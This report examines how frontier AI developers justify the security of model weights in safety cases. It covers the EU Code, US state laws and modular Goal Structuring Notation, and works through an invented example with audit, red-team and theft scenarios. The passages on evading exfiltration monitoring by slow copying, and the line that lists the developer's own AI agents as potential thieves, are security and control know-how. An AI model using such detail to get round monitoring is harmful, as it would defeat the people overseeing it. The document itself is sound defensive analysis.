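The framework's requirements for justifying risk closely follow the Code's. OpenAI says it documents why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions may undermine that justification. Its Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts inform this work. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, a serious incident can lead to a new risk assessment and an updated Model Report.

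In a separate chapter on security, OpenAI says it encrypts the weights, requires more than one person to approve access, limits the rate of access and hires outsiders to test its controls. The chapter doesn't specify which attackers these controls should stop, so the public can't tell from the framework whether OpenAI claims to stop criminal gangs, its own employees or states. This omission doesn't mean OpenAI has broken the Code, which requires the Security Goal in the confidential Model Report and lets companies remove sensitive details from public summaries.

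The two chapters don't refer to each other's conclusions. The part on accepting risk considers whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient but doesn't mention theft, and the security chapter doesn't explain how a failure would affect the decision to accept the risk. OpenAI also has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. A theft would probably begin as a cybersecurity incident, and would reach the people responsible for the risk justification only if someone recognised that it was also a serious incident under the EU rules. Given the missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, it would be unwise to assume that this would happen.

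OpenAI assigns legal responsibility for complying with SB 53 to OpenAI OpCo LLC, and for complying with the EU Code to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk. The chief information security officer is among those who may propose changes to OpenAI's framework, but the framework doesn't name that officer or anyone else as responsible for the claim that the weights are secure.

A signatory to the Code can satisfy its rules on responsibility by making an executive in charge of research or products answerable for managing systemic risk, including the response to serious incidents. A different executive, who is not responsible for research or products, then monitors that work. Because the Code includes security controls among its measures against systemic risk, the first executive would answer for both the misuse safeguards and the protection of the weights. That person might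 notice that a theft had undermined the misuse argument, but a head of research may also have strong reasons to keep the model on sale.

### Assumption, claim or separate obligation

The EU Code comes closest to treating weight security as an argued claim. A signatory must specify which attackers it aims to defend against, describe its controls and explain how they meet that goal. It must also obtain assurance that they do, and the risk from theft, like the other risks, must be acceptable. An official at the AI Office could reject a report that simply assumed the weights were secure.

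But the Code doesn't require the signatory to connect this argument to the one about misuse. The justification and the description of security belong to different parts of the Model Report, and a signatory could write both convincingly without saying that the justification depends on security. After a theft, the signatory might argue that the justification still stands because its classifiers still work. The AI Office could reply that a serious incident is a ground for an update under the Code, but the two sides would be arguing about the structure of the safety case during an emergency.

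The state laws treat weight security as a separate obligation. A large developer must publish its security practices and follow them, and the state can enforce this requirement. The developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, but neither California nor New York requires those assessments to explain what happens if the weights are stolen. An assessment could therefore assume S without saying so and still comply.

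A signatory to the EU Code can fix most of this without new rules. If it lists the theft of a usable copy of the weights among the conditions that would end its justification, a theft becomes grounds for a reassessment. The signatory would still have to decide who declares that the condition has been met, which other safety claims lose their support, and what happens to the service until the reassessment is finished.

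## A safety case with a separate security module and a named owner

A developer can specify in the safety case, before launch, who will declare that weight security has failed, which claims then lose their support, and what happens to the service. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) already has most of the parts needed for this, because aircraft engineers wanted a way to combine arguments written by different teams.

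### Modules, away goals and contracts

Modern aircraft can run many functions on shared computers, and engineers may add or move functions throughout the aircraft's life. A conventional safety case covers one fixed arrangement, so every change would require a new safety case. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed dividing the case into *modules*, each with its own claims, evidence and context. If engineers changed one function, they could rewrite its module and justify leaving the others alone.

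Other authors can rely on a module only if they know what it contains, so Kelly gives each module an *interface* with seven elements. Three list the claims the module supports, its evidence and its context. A fourth lists the claims that still need support from elsewhere. The other three list the claims, evidence and context taken from other named modules. For example, a software team might justify its level of rigour by citing an effective hardware interlock, which the hardware team argues for in its own module. Kelly compares the interface to a way of specifying software in which each part guarantees its results as long as certain conditions hold. "Safe if the weights stay secure" has the same form, and an author who fills in the interface has to state that condition.

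In GSN, an *away goal* is a claim that one module cites and another module supports. Its box shows the claim at the top and the name of the supporting module at the bottom. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group requires the citing author to repeat the claim exactly and not to argue for it again. A safety team therefore can't restate "no criminal gang obtains the weights" as "the weights are secure". The citing author also asserts that the context and assumptions of the two modules are consistent. An away goal takes about as much space on the page as an assumption, but it names the module where the reader can find the evidence.

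A *contract* records how a claim in one module supports a claim in another. It can be a table or, if the match is not exact, an argument of its own. The working group sets out four checks for the person who writes it:

- Does the supporting claim match the claim that needs support?
- Are the contexts of the two claims compatible?
- Does everything the modules cite from each other exist?
- Is the support sufficient?

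The working group illustrates the second check with a claim that must hold seven days a week, but the claim supporting it covers only Monday to Friday. The contract is invalid however good the weekday evidence is. A safety team would make the same mistake if it relied on the weights being secure for as long as its service ran, when the security team had argued only that they would be secure until March.

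An author can also write the safety argument before the security module is written, by marking the claim "to be supported by contract". The mark means that the support has to come from another module. The author may leave the mark in place once that support exists, so a reviewer has to check the higher-level diagram of the modules to see whether a contract provides the support.

The notation is less helpful for recording who is responsible. The working group's list of interface contents doesn't include a responsible person or an expiry date, so a developer has to add both. The group's example contract has a column headed "Declared in (owner)", but the owner there is a module.

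### Tying claims to measurements

The evidence in a module also goes out of date. Goemans and colleagues address this in their cyber template by attaching a policy document on how the developer will revise the safety case when circumstances change. Someone still has to notice the change, and Goemans and colleagues suggest learning about attackers' methods from governments, specialist firms and groups that share threat information.

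In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Cârlan and colleagues (2024) propose software that would help detect when a safety case needs review. They borrow two techniques from work on self-driving vehicles. A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement attached to a particular claim, with a threshold that triggers a review of the claim. A *checkable safety argument* lets software compare the argument with the records it depends on and flag a mismatch, such as a test result for an older version of the model. People still have to decide what a change means for the argument.

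Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on Goemans and colleagues' template, which is reasonable evidence that developers can attach indicators to an AI safety argument. But the template doesn't describe a real model, so the demonstration couldn't show how often the indicators would miss a problem or raise a false alarm. They also stress that the original argument has to be right. The template doesn't discuss weight theft, so a developer who attached an indicator to every claim in it would still have none for weight security.

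A useful indicator for weight security might be the number of accounts that can access the weights. Suppose the security team sets the threshold at 40 and a reorganisation raises the number from 31 to 44. Nobody has stolen anything and every control works, but more people could now steal the weights than at the last review. The number of detected thefts would be a much worse indicator, because it would stay at zero if the monitoring broke down.

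### A deployment module and its security module

The worked example that follows is original and does not come from any of these sources. Its developer, model, dates and test results are invented. The model would give novices real help with biological weapons if it had no safeguards. The developer starts training it on 1 July 2027 and opens an API service on 1 October. The deployment module has four statements:

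- D0, the top claim: on each day the service runs, the risk of novices using the model to cause large-scale harm is acceptable.
- D1: the API safeguards keep the risk from people using the service acceptable.
- W1, an away goal: no attacker of the specified kinds obtains a usable copy of the weights before 1 April 2028.
- A1, an assumption: no other attacker passes a usable copy to anyone else.

The first draft had no A1. The developer noticed the gap when it checked whether the support was sufficient. D0 holds only if novices don't get a copy from anyone, but W1 doesn't rule out theft by a state, which might then lose control of its copy. The developer has no evidence that this won't happen, so A1 remains an assumption. The published conclusion is that the risk is acceptable if no attacker outside W1 lets a copy spread. This is less reassuring than D0 alone, but it lets a board member see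 the condition.

The security module's interface contains the full wording of W1 and the details that GSN leaves out:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim W1 | From 1 July 2027 to 31 March 2028, no covered attacker obtains a usable copy of the weights from the developer or its suppliers |
| Usable copy | Enough of the weights, in unencrypted form, to run the model at close to its full ability |
| Attackers covered | Criminal gangs; all employees and contractors, including those with access to the weights and those a state has recruited; the developer's own AI agents |
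| Attackers not covered | Hacking operations that states run from outside the company |
| Owner | The head of security, by name, with a named deputy |
| Attesting reviewer | An outside security firm that did not design or run the controls |
| Expiry | End of 31 March 2028 |
| Events that void the attestation | A suspected theft; a control found switched off; a copy missing from the register of weights; a move to a new data centre; the release of an AI model that is better at hacking than those used in the tests |

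W1 starts in July because a copy stolen during or shortly after training could be as dangerous as one stolen after launch. The owner is accountable for W1 being true. The reviewer *attests* to W1 by signing a statement that the evidence supports it. If one of the listed events occurs, the signature no longer counts until the reviewer has reviewed the evidence again, though W1 may still be true. The last event is based on OpenAI's experience in July 2026, when its models became able to beat defences that had passed earlier tests.

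The developer also names a *case owner*, who is responsible for the whole argument and maintains the contract between the two modules. This person is not the head of security or the head of product.

The working group suggests giving a published claim a new identifier if an author changes its scope or context. Suppose the head of security decides in November that the team can't defend against employees with access, and removes them from the list. W1 becomes W1b, and the deployment module cites a claim that no longer exists. The case owner then has to decide whether the narrower claim is enough. Anthropic made a similar change in May 2025 by amending a footnote.

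The security team can make smaller changes, such as replacing a firewall or installing a patch, without disturbing the deployment module, as long as everything in the interface remains true. The working group warns that if each document cites an exact version of every other, revising one can force revisions to all the others. It suggests keeping a single index of the versions that belong together. In this example, the case owner keeps that index.

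### The evidence inside the security module

The security team supports W1 with three narrower claims, each covering the same period:

- W2: the required controls work wherever the weights are held.
- W3: when they work, the controls stop covered attackers on every listed route.
- W4: the list includes every practical route for those attackers.

W4 is a side-claim about completeness, like the claim that a list of hazards leaves nothing out.

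The team takes its controls from RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, a proposal published in August 2026. It contains 262 controls adapted from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They are meant to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders, and address 31 routes of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them gradually over six to 12 months.

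The developer in the example started work on its security controls in September 2026 and finished in June 2027, before it had any weights to protect. A company that already had a dangerous model in September 2026 could also have finished by June, but its controls would be little evidence of whether somebody had stolen the weights in the meantime.

An inspector's report that all 262 controls are installed supports only part of W2, because an exemption can defeat an installed control. For example, the company may require a second person to approve requests for the weights but exempt an old maintenance account. An exemption defeated a control at Anthropic, where contractors used Claude for months without the classifiers that should have covered them. Counting controls can also mislead, because a company with 261 of the 262 may lack the one that would have stopped a particular thief.

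Even if every control works, attackers may still get through. RAND chose its controls for AI developers in general, but a gang attacks a particular company, and each company has different software, buildings and staff. For example, one control might encrypt the weights in storage and another might record everyone who opens the storage. Both could work perfectly while a thief copied the unencrypted weights from the memory of a machine running the model. The team therefore needs separate evidence for W3. It also needs evidence about its own AI agents, because the controls are aimed at criminals and insiders.

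For W4, the team can compare the new list of 31 attack routes with the one in RAND's earlier report on weight security. That report identified 38 distinct routes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The new list may divide the routes differently or leave out the less feasible ones, but the head of security should be able to account for each of the 38 and should then ask which routes both lists miss.

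#### Audits and attacks

An auditor provides most of the evidence for W2 by trying to open the weights without approval, comparing the accounts that have access with the written policy, and reading the list of exceptions. Checking a sample of servers isn't enough. If 30 of the developer's 600 servers had a faulty control, an auditor who picked 30 at random would miss all the faulty ones about one time in five. It is better to have software check the settings on every server and leave the auditor to examine what the software can't.

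A red team provides the evidence for W3. Suppose outside testers make 20 separate attempts to steal a dummy file as large as the weights, and all 20 fail. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because if each attempt had a 14 per cent chance of success, all 20 would still fail about one time in 20. If five gangs then attacked with the same chance each, at least one would be slightly more likely than not to succeed. To show with 95 per cent confidence, from failed attempts alone, that the five gangs had less than a 5 per cent chance between them, the developer would need about 290 failed attempts.

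Few developers could pay for that many attempts, so the testers should also report how far each attempt got. Some attempts should start with an advantage, such as control of an engineer's laptop or an account that can request access. This shows whether the later defences work when the earlier ones have failed.

In the example, the weights fill 2 terabytes and the developer limits outgoing data to 10 megabytes a second. Testers make 12 attempts to copy the dummy file, and the slowest alarm comes after five hours, when they have copied 180 gigabytes, or 9 per cent of the file. This is good evidence that the monitoring would catch a thief copying at full speed in time. But a thief who copies at a hundredth of that speed could finish in about 231 days, within the nine months that W1 covers. The reviewer should ask whether anyone tested slow copying, and whether the monitoring adds up small transfers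 over several months.

The reports themselves may be wrong. In GSN, a small black square shows that a separate argument supports confidence in a piece of evidence or a step. In the working group's example, a small doubt about an insulin pump's design document is acceptable because testing the finished pump should reveal any mistake in it. Similarly, if an auditor wrongly reports that a control works, red-team testers who attack it may discover the mistake, so they shouldn't simply rely on the auditor's findings.

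### A theft, a failed audit and an expired attestation

The table shows how three separate events would affect the claims. GSN marks every defeated claim with the same cross, so the developer needs to add a word to show whether the claim is refuted or only unsupported.

| Claim | Confirmed theft | Failed audit, no known theft | Expired attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0: Risk is acceptable on each day of service | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported from 1 April |
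| D1: Safeguards limit the risk from the service | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| A1: Other attackers don't pass on a copy (assumed) | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| W1: No covered attacker obtains a usable copy | Refuted | Unsupported | Unaffected |
| W2: Required controls work everywhere | Unsupported | Refuted | Unaffected |
| W3: Working controls stop covered attackers | Unsupported | Unaffected | Unaffected |
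| W4: The list of routes is complete | Unsupported | Unaffected | Unaffected |

**The theft.** On 12 January 2028, police find a complete, unencrypted copy of the weights on a criminal gang's server, and the developer's logs confirm that the gang broke in. This refutes W1. If W2, W3 and W4 had all been true, the gang would have failed, so at least one of them is false. Until investigators find out which, the developer can't rely on any of them. If someone had left a control switched off, W2 was false, and the team can check the developer's other models for the same mistake. If every control was working, the same controls may not be enough to protect the other models, which weakens the security modules for those models too.

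The head of security has to tell the case owner within an hour. The case owner marks D0 as unsupported the same day, withdraws the published conclusion and informs the board. The legal team makes any reports the law requires. Closing the route the gang used won't make W1 true again for this model.

The remaining remedies aim to limit the spread. Police can seize servers, websites can remove copies, and the developer can pay people to search black markets for more copies. If this produced good evidence that very few novices could get the model, the developer could replace W1 with a claim about how far the model had spread and argue for D0 again. As with the theft traced through the misuse case, the risk might still be below the threshold.

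The case owner also has to decide whether to keep the service open. Closing the service would not recover the copy, so the owner may let customers keep using it, but the developer can't tell them that the risk is acceptable until it has a new argument.

**The failed audit.** Suppose instead that on 12 January an auditor finds that for 19 days in December, one data centre did not require a second person's approval. This refutes W2, because a required control wasn't working. W1 may well be true, but it has lost part of its support, and D0 therefore loses support too.

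The head of security can switch the control back on within minutes, but W1 also covers December, so the team has to find out whether anyone exploited the gap. If complete logs show that three employees opened the weights on those days, each for a known reason, and that no unusual transfers followed, the reviewer could attest to W1 again, using the logs as evidence in place of the missing approvals. If nobody kept the logs, the team may never be able to support W1 again, and the case owner would have to tell the board that the developer doesn't know whether it still has the only copy.

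Pausing the service is more useful here than after a confirmed theft, because the weights may not have been stolen. The developer can take them off customer-facing servers and lock them in storage while it looks for other gaps. Pausing costs the developer revenue, and the case owner might decide against it if the logs were good and the gap was small.

In the third version, the only problem is that the reviewer is late, so the attestation expires. On 1 April the claims about July to March are as well supported as they were the day before, but the service is still running and W1 doesn't cover 1 April. This is the same mismatch as using weekday evidence for a claim about the whole week.

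The case owner has to get the review finished, and the head of security has to supply up-to-date evidence. The new claim should keep the start date of 1 July 2027 and run to a later end date. When the reviewer signed in October, the claim about the following months was a forecast, and a thief might have taken the weights in February. The renewal is a chance to check whether the forecast was right.

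If nothing happened on 1 April, people would soon ignore the date. Closing the service at midnight seems excessive, though, because customers would lose access over a late report even though the danger might not have changed. A sensible rule would let the case owner extend the old attestation once, in writing, for up to 30 days, provided every indicator was within its threshold. After that, the service would close until the reviewer signed.

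### Keeping the evidence away from attackers

A safety case that contained all this evidence would help a thief. The audit report lists the exceptions, and the red team's report describes which attempts came closest. Even a list of missing controls would be useful, since RAND's proposal matches controls to routes of attack. A developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to write "the weights are secure" as an assumption and leave out the evidence.

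But the developer can keep the evidence secret and still argue the claim. According to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), authors can publish several interfaces to the same module, with different contents for different parties. Engineers use this, for example, to protect suppliers' trade secrets. In the worked example, the attesting reviewer would see everything, the regulator would see the claims and the reviewer's full report, and the public would see a summary.

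The rules for these shorter interfaces also limit what the developer can hide. The working group says that an interface that includes a claim should also include all the context and assumptions related to it. A public summary of W1 would therefore have to include its dates, the meaning of "usable copy" and the attackers it leaves out. The developer should add the names of the owner and the reviewer, the expiry date and whether the claim is currently supported. None of this would help a thief much, since even a state's hackers probably wouldn't learn anything from reading that the developer doesn't claim to stop them.

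The current status is harder to disclose, because announcing that W1 has lost its support alerts attackers to a possible gap. After the failed audit, the developer could tell the regulator at once and wait to tell the public until it has closed the gap, for up to perhaps 30 days. After a confirmed theft, the developer has much less reason to wait, since other people may need to protect themselves.

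Confidential review prevents outside experts from looking for mistakes the reviewer has missed, and a reviewer who depends on the developer for future work may be reluctant to give a failing verdict. A regulator could reduce the second problem by choosing the reviewer. The public summary should also state what the reviewer examined, what the developer withheld and whether anything withheld weakens the conclusion. The redacted caveats on unidentified controls in Anthropic's August 2026 report illustrate the need for this disclosure.

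### Who checks the gap between the modules

Dividing the argument makes it easier for each team to assume that the other has checked something. Suppose the product team agrees to run the model in a partner's data centre. It expects the security team to examine the site, since W1 is the security team's claim. The security team works from its register of weights, which doesn't list the new site because nobody has reported it. Both modules look complete and both teams have done what their documents require, but a copy of the weights is now in a building that nobody has examined.

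The interface should prevent this, because a move to a new data centre voids the attestation. That works only if the product team knows about the rule and reports the move. Kelly points out that engineers can reason separately about two parts of a system only if they also have an argument that the parts don't interfere with each other. Here the product team can make W1 false without changing the security module, so somebody has to watch for changes that do this.

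Johnson and Kelly's scheduled meetings between safety and security teams would help, but the new site might open between meetings. It is more reliable to make the case owner responsible for the contract, including its four checks, and to require the owner's approval for any change to where the weights are held. The product team then can't open the site without asking someone whose job is to know what W1 covers. The owner alone is also at fault for a missed check, and so has a strong reason to ask awkward questions.

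A single undivided safety case would have no gap between modules, but the developer would have to keep the whole document confidential or separate out the security evidence anyway. The safety team would also have to deal with every change to a password policy. Large documents have hidden gaps too, because specialists may read only their own chapters.

Nobody is likely to be expert in both biological weapons and data-centre security, so the case owner will depend on specialists in each. This is acceptable if the owner has the authority to make them answer questions and to close the service if they can't. Giving the job to someone whose bonus depends on the launch would be a mistake. The deputy can cover when the owner is ill or on holiday, and the outside reviewer, who should be able to go directly to the board, provides some protection against the owner's mistakes.
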